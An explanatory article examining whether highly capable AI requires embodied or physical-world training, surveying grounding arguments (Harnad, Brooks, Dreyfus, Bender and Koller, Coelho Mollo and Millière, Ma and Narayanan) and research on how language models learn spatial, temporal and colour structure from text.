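# Whether highly capable AI requires training on physical-world and embodied experience

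## What the claim says, and the different claims it covers

Language models, the neural networks inside systems such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text, and most current ones also learn from images and from tasks that a computer can grade. Some researchers think an AI will stay limited until it learns from the physical world, by watching it or acting in it. Others think a highly capable AI can get nearly everything it needs from text, images and software, and that a body matters only for physical work.

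A model that proves a theorem receives and returns symbols, and another program can check every step. A robot opening an unfamiliar jar faces a lid that may be stuck, greasy or cross-threaded. How hard to grip and when to stop twisting depend on the lid's resistance, which nobody has recorded for this jar and which the robot can detect only after it has started. AI systems have come much further with theorems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled with reasoning about physical space. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) pointed out that an AI system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass yet be unable to estimate the glass's mass, hold it steadily or detect that it has begun to slip.

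Whether physical tasks are hard for AI is a separate question from whether physical training would improve its abstract reasoning, though people on both sides often conflate the two. When a robot drops a jar, this shows that handling jars is hard, but not that a theorem-proving system would be better if it had spent years practicing with them.

### How a language model is trained

Developers begin with a network of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they feed the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a confident wrong prediction receives a much larger penalty than a less confident one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce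 the penalty, and the process repeats. Bengio and colleagues say this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A network trained with this procedure can learn about the physical world because people write about it, even though nothing in the procedure is specific to the physical world. A network that has to continue "she dropped the glass on the concrete and it" will do better if its weights reflect the fact that glass breaks.

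Reinforcement learning comes later. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from checking whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Current language models therefore do learn from the consequences of their actions, though they act on a code interpreter rather than physical objects.

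Opening a jar would also supply a verifiable reward, since the lid either comes off or stays on. However, a failed attempt may break the jar, whereas a program can restart a failed coding exercise at once. *Physical AI* observes that physical systems generally lack an exact, inexpensive reset.

### A ladder of training experience

The ladder below sorts training data by how much of the world it records. It adapts an ordering that *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) proposed for research on language, which has five "world scopes": a curated corpus, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment and social interaction.

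| Rung | What the record holds | Examples | World scope in Bisk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | What people wrote | Books, web pages, program code | Corpus and internet |
| Images and recorded video | How things looked, moved and sounded | Photographs, films, egocentric video (shot from the viewpoint of a person doing a task) | Perception |
| Action in software or simulation | Actions, with consequences that a program computed | Coding exercises, games, simulated houses | Embodiment, in a virtual world |
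| Action through a body in the physical world | Actions, with what the sensors registered before and after | A robot's own attempts; teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely | Embodiment, in the real world |

Bisk and colleagues illustrated the progression from text to physical experience by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana. A system trained on a small corpus learns little beyond the fact that all three words are nouns for things one can hold. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs both roll. Pictures and video show how easily each object deforms, but probably mislead about force because people treat baseballs so roughly. A system that has handled the objects can recognize that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and can be eaten. Bisk and colleagues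 also predicted that a system with endless hours of video would probably still fail to tell whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. That prediction was risky, since somebody may have written the answer down, or a model may be able to work it out from what it has read about lift.

Their two text scopes become one rung here, because every current language model trains on text at internet scale. Their social scope drops out because the dispute over physical experience is narrower than their aim of explaining how a learner acquires language, which they took to require cooperating with people. The larger change is to split embodiment in two. Bisk and colleagues put a maze on a screen, a simulated house and a real robot on one level. But by their own test, a learner has not reached that level if one can list its possible actions and their consequences,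 and they conceded that the actions can be listed even in complex simulators. The split also has a practical basis, because a simulator contains only the friction its makers put into it, which may differ from the friction of a real lid.

Learning from video also differs from learning by acting. A video of someone opening a jar shows the lid turning but doesn't record the torque. Interaction data pair an agent's actions with what it sensed before and after them, so a system can learn the effects of its own actions. Either kind of data can train a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. Developers freely combine different kinds of training data. For example, a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction into movements, usually starts from a network pretrained on text and pictures.

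Grounding links a symbol to something outside the system of symbols, and this link fixes what the symbol is about. Philosophers call the question of where such links come from the symbol grounding problem. Embodiment means having a body whose sensors and actions affect what the system perceives next in the physical world. This coupling of senses and movement is called sensorimotor. A computer in a data centre is a physical object, but that by itself does not make it embodied. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) similarly distinguishes physical form, which most technology has, from a body, which is the means and the basis of experience.

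Many researchers, however, also apply "embodied AI" to simulated agents. *Physical AI* uses the term in its title only for systems that operate in a feedback loop with real physical processes. These include systems with no body in the ordinary sense, such as a learned controller for the magnets of a fusion reactor. The paper also argues that digital models can learn useful regularities from descriptions, images and video, and it warns against concluding that they have no physical knowledge. It treats as an open question whether those regularities support reliable action when objects and conditions change.

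### Four claims

The strongest version of the claim is that physical experience is necessary in principle, so that no system, however it is trained, could be intelligent or understand what its words are about without it. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* comes close to this view. It argues that symbols have to be grounded in experience, and that humans have experience because they are embodied agents who act on the world. Extending this point about humans to every possible mind requires a separate argument.

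A single system with no physical experience would refute the in-principle claim if it did everything the claim's defenders count as intelligent. Defenders could reply that performance is not understanding, but then no test score would count for or against the claim, and it would no longer be a prediction about what AI will be able to do. Or they could reply that the system got its experience from the embodied people who wrote its training text. That reply concedes a good deal, because it accepts that physical experience can be acquired second-hand, through text.

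A more modest claim is that physical experience is necessary in practice, with current methods. Bisk and colleagues argued along these lines in 2020, citing diminishing returns from larger models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored within a few points of one another, all below 68%. A model with 175 billion gained 8 points but still got a quarter of the test wrong. They inferred that models had little left to learn from text and would need perception to learn the rest.

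It would count against the in-practice claim if models improved steadily at the disputed ability by training on more text, images and software, with no physical data. A plateau supports the claim only if methods stay the same, and they have changed. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements came increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computation at the time of use. Capability may therefore keep rising even if gains from pretraining on text level off. Most leading models now train on images too, so their successes do not show that text alone is enough, and their failures at spatial reasoning do not show what more video or robot data would have fixed.

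Physical experience may be unnecessary but make learning more efficient. Bisk and colleagues gave a reason to expect this too, arguing that a learner that can cross-reference sight, sound and words learns more from each than it would from any one alone. This efficiency claim is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers can train matched models on the same budget, one with physical data and one without, and compare their scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. If adding physical data doesn't change the curve for legal reasoning or algebra, the claim fails for those abilities. The result can depend heavily on whether efficiency is measured per hour of experience or per dollar. An hour of robot experience might teach more than an hour of reading and still be a bad purchase if the same money buys a vast amount of text.

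Finally, physical experience may be necessary only for physical tasks. This bodily-tasks claim could be wrong in two ways, though it sounds cautious. It would be too weak if some abstract ability, such as planning or geometry, stayed out of reach until developers added robot data, and too strong if a controller trained only on text, video and simulation opened jars as well as one with months of physical practice.

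The in-principle claim contradicts the bodily-tasks claim, but the efficiency claim does not. Handling objects could speed up a model's learning of geometry even if the model could also learn it without handling them. A robot's failure to handle a jar is direct evidence about the bodily-tasks claim but has little bearing on the other three. People still cite such failures as evidence that language models lack real intelligence.

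### What "highly capable" means

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for what counts as highly capable AI. One standard is matching a remote worker, who does a whole job through a screen. The job needs no body, so physical experience matters only if the AI cannot learn what the job requires from records. Whether it can is an open question for the work of an engineer reviewing the design of a bracket or an insurer judging photographs of flood damage, but much less so for the work of a tax adviser.

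Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a standard close to this in *A Definition of AGI*, but they measure abilities rather than jobs. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators or sensors. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored four out of ten for visual processing. Its worst result was zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories, which has no obvious connection to lacking a body. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could score 95% on cognitive tests of this kind and still lack motor control, touch or the ability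 to find its way around a real place.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also list ten mental faculties, but they define one of them, generation, as the ability to produce outputs that include motor movements. A system without a body might therefore fall short on their list even if it passes on the other. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so its training history does not matter in itself. An earlier Google DeepMind framework took a position in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it as holding that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for generality.

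Automating research is another standard, and how much physical work it involves depends on the field. Mathematics and experiments on new ways to train neural networks can be done entirely on computers, but chemistry requires physical lab work. An AI could direct a human technician to mix the samples and report the measurements. Whether that counts as automated research depends on whether the standard covers only the thinking or all of the laboratory's work. The charter of the AI company OpenAI has the same ambiguity. It defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so the physical skill required depends on how much of that work is physical and how large a majority "most" means.

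The widest standard is the ability to do everything a person can do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that definitions framed around "cognitive tasks" seem to exclude physical ones such as locomotion, and are therefore not general. They doubt that people are general either. They argue that evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, while for computers the order is reversed, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. It implies that the widest standard adds the tasks whose difficulty people tend to underestimate.

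The usual example of that standard is a test from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. One participant in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* set out the procedure. The robot starts at the door of an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to the test and has no other link to the experimenters. It must knock or ring, explain itself, enter when invited, find the kitchen, locate the supplies and equipment, and make the coffee. A fair amount of this is conversation and search, which don't require unusual dexterity. Not everyone who likes the test makes it compulsory. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed that a single system should succeed at three or more of five tasks, one of which is the coffee test, so a system could qualify without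 passing it.

Wozniak's test also measures a robot's performance, not its training. A robot trained entirely in simulation could pass. A robot with a sound plan but clumsy fingers would fail, and an observer might not be able to tell its failure from that of a robot whose training had never covered kitchens.

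## Arguments that understanding needs contact with the world, and the replies

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that a system trained only on words could never find and make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Others argue that such a system might talk flawlessly about coffee without its words referring to anything.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. This would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since code-breakers do something similar with ancient scripts by using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning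 Chinese as a first language, who would keep looking up meaningless symbols and finding more of them. He said a computer program that only manipulates symbols is closer to the position of this first-language learner.

His argument runs as follows:

1. A symbol system combines and rearranges its symbols according to explicit rules, and those rules depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. Rules about shapes do not settle what the symbols are about.
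3. So whatever meaning the symbols have comes from the people who interpret them, as with the words in a book.
4. A person's thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter.
5. Thinking therefore cannot consist only of manipulating symbols.

Harnad relied for the second premise on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself carrying out by hand every step of a program that converses in Chinese. Searle would produce the right answers without understanding a word of the language.

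Harnad proposed building meaning up from perception instead. A system would first form analog copies of what reaches its senses, which let it tell two horses apart. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Names learned this way can be combined to define new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are both linked to perception, then "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, is linked through them, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggested that a neural network could find the distinguishing features by learning from sensory input paired with names.

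On this account, most words might need no direct experience. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) and its follow-up, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), examine how many words a learner must acquire by other means before definitions can supply the rest. If the dictionary is drawn as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines, a starting vocabulary is large enough exactly when removing it leaves no loop of words that define one another. Both papers consider it likely that the starting words come from sensorimotor experience, but neither tries to prove it.

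Harnad's remedy also requires less than a body. He counted manipulating objects among the human abilities that a theory of mind must explain, but his behavioural test for grounding requires only that a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A system with a camera and no limbs could pass much of that test. If the argument succeeds, it shows that understanding needs perception, the second rung of the ladder, but not that it needs physical action.

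Harnad was arguing against the physical symbol system hypothesis, which the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated in 1976. They held that a physical device that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligent action, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be such a device. Because the hypothesis is about action, it could be true even if Harnad is right about meaning, just as a chess program can win games even if nothing inside it refers to chess.

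Defenders such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that this leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved. If every defining word in the dictionary came with a connection to the thing it named, he argued, we would hardly need the definitions. This is a good objection to building the symbolic part of a mind first and adding a camera afterwards, but it is less clear that it applies to language models. Harnad said that neural networks are not symbol systems, because their connections do not break down and recombine according to a formal syntax. His first premise is therefore false of language models, and anyone who wants to use the argument against them has to rebuild it.

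### Robots without a central plan, and skill without rules

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to symbolic AI on engineering grounds. AI researchers had divided intelligence into pieces such as vision, planning and language, and expected the pieces to fit together one day. Brooks argued that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" to divide correctly (reprinted in Anna Jordanous's retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, 2020). A planner that receives a list of objects and positions does not have to do the hard part, which is producing that list from camera images. He concluded that researchers should build complete creatures that sense and act in the real world from the start, and add abilities gradually.

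In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) offered as evidence his mobile robots, which operated unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central system that held a model of the world and issued orders. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he argued that the design of computers had shaped how researchers understood thinking, but that animal intelligence works completely differently.

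Brooks's robots showed that a machine can get around an office without a central model, but not that the same method would lead to geometry or law. His argument against dividing up intelligence is also weaker now, because developers of language models train one network on one objective, without deciding in advance where grammar ends and planning begins. Even if Brooks was entirely right about the symbolic AI of 1991, it does not follow that the alternative must be a robot.

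The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long made a related argument, most fully in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Following a rule takes judgement about when it applies. If that judgement also came from following rules, those rules would require further rules, and so on without end. At some point people must simply respond to the situation, as they have learned to through practice. For example, a cook whose recipe calls for kneading dough until it is elastic learns what counts as elastic by handling dough. Dreyfus concluded that no set of explicit rules could reproduce expert skill, and that having a body is part of how people acquire it.

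Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules were a poor way to capture skill, but that half of the argument does not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples. Language models still face a problem, because if experts cannot put a skill into words, their words may not contain enough for a model to learn it.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite Dreyfus for the worry that the real world contains more than symbols can convey. They link it to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which comes from physical experience and is hard to put into words. They reply with Claude Shannon's theorem that a signal containing no frequency above some limit can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken at more than twice that limit. They add that neural networks can approximate continuous functions as closely as one likes, that human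 senses also have finite resolution, and that combining several kinds of input conveys more than text alone.

None of this shows that prose is enough. If the force on a jar lid varies at up to 500 cycles per second, Shannon's theorem implies that slightly more than 1,000 readings per second would capture it completely, but somebody still has to fit the sensor and take the readings. Similarly, the approximation result guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it from the data available. Ma and Narayanan soundly answer the claim that digital systems cannot represent a continuous world, but Polanyi's problem was with the limits of what people can put into words.

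### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the dispute to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself.

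Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. Text contains only the expressions. They argue that a learner cannot recover speakers' intentions from text unless it can form and test guesses about them, so a model trained only on text does not learn meaning. They also predict that the model's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of someone whose words have grounding. The octopus in their thought experiment gets by in small talk but fails when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult.

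The prediction has held up less well than the argument about meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their retelling, the octopus is never detected, and they ask whether its messages would mean anything even then.

The octopus in the original story could also fail either because it has never perceived a coconut or because it has overheard only two people, and the story does not separate these causes. A language model has read what a great many people wrote about levers, ropes, siege engines and coconuts, so asking it a castaway's question does not isolate the effect of never having seen any of them. Bender and Koller could reply that the model's answers will still eventually diverge from a person's on some harder question, but that prediction is hard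 to test until somebody specifies the question.

However, right answers don't refute their conclusion about meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends that conclusion with a similar argument, which holds that the same expression can refer to different things on different occasions and that the speaker's intention determines which. If language models have no such intentions, nothing makes their output mean one thing rather than another. On this view, a model's instructions for building a catapult would be meaningless even if the catapult worked.

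### Borrowed grounding

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière gave the most detailed reply. They accepted that Harnad's problem carries over to neural networks. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors are therefore still connected only to one another and not to the world, which is the problem Harnad described for symbols.

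They then distinguished five things that researchers call grounding. A word may be linked to the thing it refers to, to sensory and motor representations within the same system, to other words, to an understanding that two speakers reach in conversation, or to facts in a database. Only the first link, which they call referential grounding, connects a word to the world. The others connect one representation to another without explaining how either came to be about anything. They object that Harnad makes a connection of this kind when he ties the word "horse" to an image of a horse. Harnad had conceded that such an image no more means a horse than a photograph does. He thought meaning appeared only once the names formed a system that could pass his behavioural test.

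To loosen the association between grounding and sensation, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers would collect recordings from millions of people and train a network on them to predict the next few seconds. The network would have very rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would still be learning from a record of other people's contact with the world, which is the same complaint made about language models. They agreed that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but regarded this as a difference of degree.

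The version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in 2026 sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection, such as evolution or learning, must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Both conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by what it has the function of indicating. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because smoke cannot be mistaken. Certain neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function, and this possibility of error makes its activity a representation.

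Language models carry information about the world indirectly, because what people perceive affects what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière compared this to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still refer to it. It is harder to show that training selects for internal states that carry this information, because a network learning to predict the next word is scored on whether it matches the text, not on whether the text is true. But developers then train chatbots on human ratings, which depend partly on whether answers are true, so this training favours internal states that help produce true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested more tentatively that predicting text might be enough by itself in narrow domains such as board games.

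On this view, grounding depends on training history, and a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. SayCan, a Google system, used a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body did not contribute to the model's grounding. Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated room to learn that an unfamiliar object was a "dax", and rewarded it for picking up the dax when asked. Coelho Mollo and Millière had little doubt that this agent achieved grounding, though it existed only in software. They later wrote on the Brains Blog that vision-language-action models are now the more interesting case, because their training links perception and movement to success at a task.

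A weakness in this account is that training on human ratings rewards answers that people judge to be true, so a network might learn only what sounds true to raters. Raters will recognise the correct capital of France, but a wrong answer to a hard medical question can sound true to them. Tests that run a model's code avoid this problem, though they connect the model only to the behaviour of a program.

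Commenters on the blog post raised another problem. One observed that a thermometer's reading tracks the temperature, though the thermometer understands nothing. Another asked about an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states produce the right behaviour. By the two conditions, the controller seems to have grounding as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they explicitly do not claim that grounding brings understanding or a mind. But if such a controller has grounding, we learn little about a language model's intelligence from finding that it has grounding too. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but maintains that the problem of grounding remains unsolved.

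Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem*, start from much the same facts and reach the opposite verdict. They hold that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that humans have already grounded. In their formal framework, *h* stands for a person's situation, including what the person knows and wants to find out. *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set of propositions that an idealised human could draw from reliable content in that situation, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set that a reader would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound when

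*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

so that it asserts nothing the ideal human reader could not have concluded. Any proposition outside the human set is a hallucination. If people in different situations type the same prompt, a fully safe answer has to lie in the intersection of their human sets. Someone in England and someone in Alabama may both ask when the sun sets in Birmingham, and the model should then assert only what is correct for both cities, or ask which one they mean.

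Humans also have direct access to the world through experience, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the competence of language models comes entirely from human experience and practices.

Soundness in this sense differs from truth. If reliable sources share an error, a model can repeat it without hallucinating, and a true statement counts as a hallucination if no reader could have justified it from the sources. The framework therefore measures a model against the human record, and going beyond that record earns no credit. This still leaves much room for ability, because an ideal reader could derive new theorems from what people have already written, though not this morning's pressure reading from a particular boiler.

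Coelho Mollo and Millière think borrowed grounding counts as the model's own, just as a person's secondhand thoughts about uranium count as that person's own. Floridi and colleagues think it does not. The two views do not imply different scores on any exam.

### An argument for intelligence without a body

Tan and Jaiswal claimed in 2023 that general intelligence cannot emerge without embodiment. To establish this, they would need to explain why nothing else could supply what a body does. How bold the claim is depends on whether "general" intelligence includes physical tasks such as opening jars.

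Ma and Narayanan argue that such claims are false. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as assigning consistent values to symbols based on things in a reality outside the symbols. That reality may be digital. They argue that an agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and can learn from experience, and they discuss each trait in turn.

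| Trait | Does it need grounding? | Why it needs no body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes. A goal ranks some states above others, and correlations between symbols provide no ranking. | Survival is only a hard and lengthy goal, and a digital environment could pose one as hard. |
| Prediction | No. Language models predict text from its statistics alone. | The same approach works for any digital signal. |
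| Understanding causes | Yes. An agent has to act, in an environment with consistent rules, and see what changes. | Software tools also return the consequences of an action. |
| Learning from experience | Yes. An agent has to tell better outcomes from worse ones. | Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error. |

Ma and Narayanan draw two conclusions from this, that intelligence does not require embodiment and that it does require grounding.

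If the four traits are enough for intelligence, and a system without a body can have all four, then such a system can be intelligent.

The conclusion about grounding does not follow, because Ma and Narayanan claim only that the traits are sufficient, and there may be other means. A bicycle is enough to get someone to work, and it needs tyres, but people who walk to work do not need tyres. In an appendix they add that prediction alone satisfies none of the definitions of intelligence they consider, but this rules out only one way of being intelligent without grounding. They also use "grounding" for two different things. A score specifies which states a learner should seek, but it does not by itself settle what the learner's symbols refer to, which was Harnad's question.

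It is harder to tell how far the result about embodiment follows from the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan supported their choice of four traits by arguing that an agent with them would satisfy each of five published definitions. But one of those definitions, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", whereas Ma and Narayanan interpret intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment. On that interpretation, an agent that lives on the internet doesn't need physical intuition, because nothing in its environment requires it. Someone whose standard is everything a person can do will reject that step and therefore the proof, while someone whose standard is a remote worker will probably accept the step but would hardly have needed the proof to be convinced. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other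 definitions could lead to other conclusions.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate the argument with a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns, and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative human sets the goal, gets it past checks that block bots, and carries out its instructions, but contributes no ideas. The example makes disembodied intelligence easy to picture, but it is weak evidence because Ma and Narayanan stipulate that the agent is "implemented optimally". Their opponents dispute whether anyone can build such an agent without physical training. The agent can also act physically through the human, as long as it can describe what it wants done.

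Ma and Narayanan then concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because it is so difficult to build a digital environment that is both complex and consistent. They go further on physical intuition, saying that a system could in theory learn it from images and audio, but very inefficiently, and that embodied experience may be the only tractable way. They therefore reject the claim that physical experience is necessary in principle, but accept much of the claim that it makes learning more efficient and some of the claim that it is necessary in practice. Their reason for expecting embodiment to come first is odd, though, because their own example of a complex digital environment is the internet, which already exists.

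### What a model means and what it can do

Arguments that a language model does not mean anything seldom support the conclusion that it cannot do a task, and vice versa. Harnad's argument, the argument from speakers' intentions, and the disagreement over borrowed grounding all concern meaning. Even if the sceptics are right about all three, a language model could still prepare a correct tax return. And if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's words can be about uranium even when what it says about uranium is wrong.

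An argument that a system's words mean nothing establishes a limit on its capability only if such a system must eventually fail at something. Bender and Koller predicted that such a system's language use would diverge, and Ma and Narayanan write that a program that manipulates symbols without interacting with anything could not generalise beyond its training. Both are predictions about behaviour, which a philosophical argument about reference cannot prove. A critic who relies on either should be able to say which task the system will fail.

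Brooks, Dreyfus, and Tan and Jaiswal were all arguing about capability from the outset. Dreyfus's argument, when applied to learning from text instead of writing rules, best identifies the tasks to worry about, which are those that people do well but describe badly. Someone who has opened hundreds of jars usually knows when a lid is about to give, but would struggle to write down how, so a model's training text may not contain a clear account of it. Researchers would need to test networks to find out whether they can work it out from everything else people have written.

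## What language models learn about the physical world from text

People write about glass breaking, so a language model can learn that glass breaks. Text also reflects physical facts that nobody meant to record. For example, snow falls in winter, so "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Learning this pattern helps a model predict text, and a model that learns thousands of such patterns could infer the order of the months without reading a calendar.

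### How word counts can produce a calendar

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Take January, April, July and October, and count how often each pair appears close together in a large body of text. Then compare the count with what chance would produce if writers scattered the words independently:

score(*i*, *j*) = log₂ [ *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*)) ]

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding the two words together, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the probabilities of finding each word. Linguists call this score pointwise mutual information. Suppose that, compared with chance, a month appears twice as often near another mention of itself, equally often near a month three months away, and half as often near the month six months away. The scores are then 1, 0 and −1.

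| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a program must give each month two coordinates so that, for any two months, the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates equals their score. Placing January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1) does this exactly, and every other solution is a rotation or reflection of this one. The months lie on a circle in calendar order, although the program used only counts.

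Word embeddings are vectors computed from counts of how often words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves that if the chance of two words appearing together depends mainly on how far apart the things they name are in time or space, the embeddings take on a matching shape. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the twelve months form a circle, while historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns in the embeddings change gradually across the map. The internal vectors of large language models have similar shapes.

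Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia counts. The months (excluding May, which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are also seasonal, such as "ski" for December and "beach" and "hurricane" for August. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

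A learner therefore doesn't need sentences such as "February comes after January" to learn the order of the months, because the evidence is spread across much of the vocabulary. But learning from word patterns in this way works only for physical quantities that affect which words people use together, such as the date or a town's location. The force needed to open a particular jar probably has very little effect on vocabulary.

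### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether this extends to perception. The study used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. It located the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. It then compared this arrangement with that of the vectors for colour words in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

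The first test used the 18 most common colour terms to check whether colours that look alike have names with similar vectors. It compared the ranking of colour pairs by visual similarity with their ranking by vector similarity, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.26 and 0.25, and RoBERTa reached 0.33 in one setup. These correlations are real but weak, and fastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23.

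Their second test looked more impressive, but simple co-occurrence counts alone could produce most of the result. They fitted a formula that converts word vectors into colour coordinates. Its score was the share of the variation in colour it explained, minus the share it explained after they had shuffled the colours. The best language model scored 0.78, and the co-occurrence counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

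In the second test, Abdou and colleagues gave each chip a vector by averaging the vectors of the names people had chosen for it, weighted by how often people chose them. The model's side of the comparison therefore included the judgements of people who had seen the chip, and the shuffled control does not measure how much that helped. The first test avoids this problem, so it is the better guide to what the models had learned from text. Its results suggest that text conveys roughly which colours resemble each other, and that models of that period extracted only a little more of this information than older methods did.

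### Maps and timelines inside a model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines, all with known dates.

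They then fitted a probe, which is a simple formula that tries to predict a known fact from a model's activations. If *A* holds the activations for all the names and *Y* holds their true coordinates, the probe is the set of weights *W* that minimises

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples, and λ sets the balance between the two. Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on names they had not used to fit it. They reported *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

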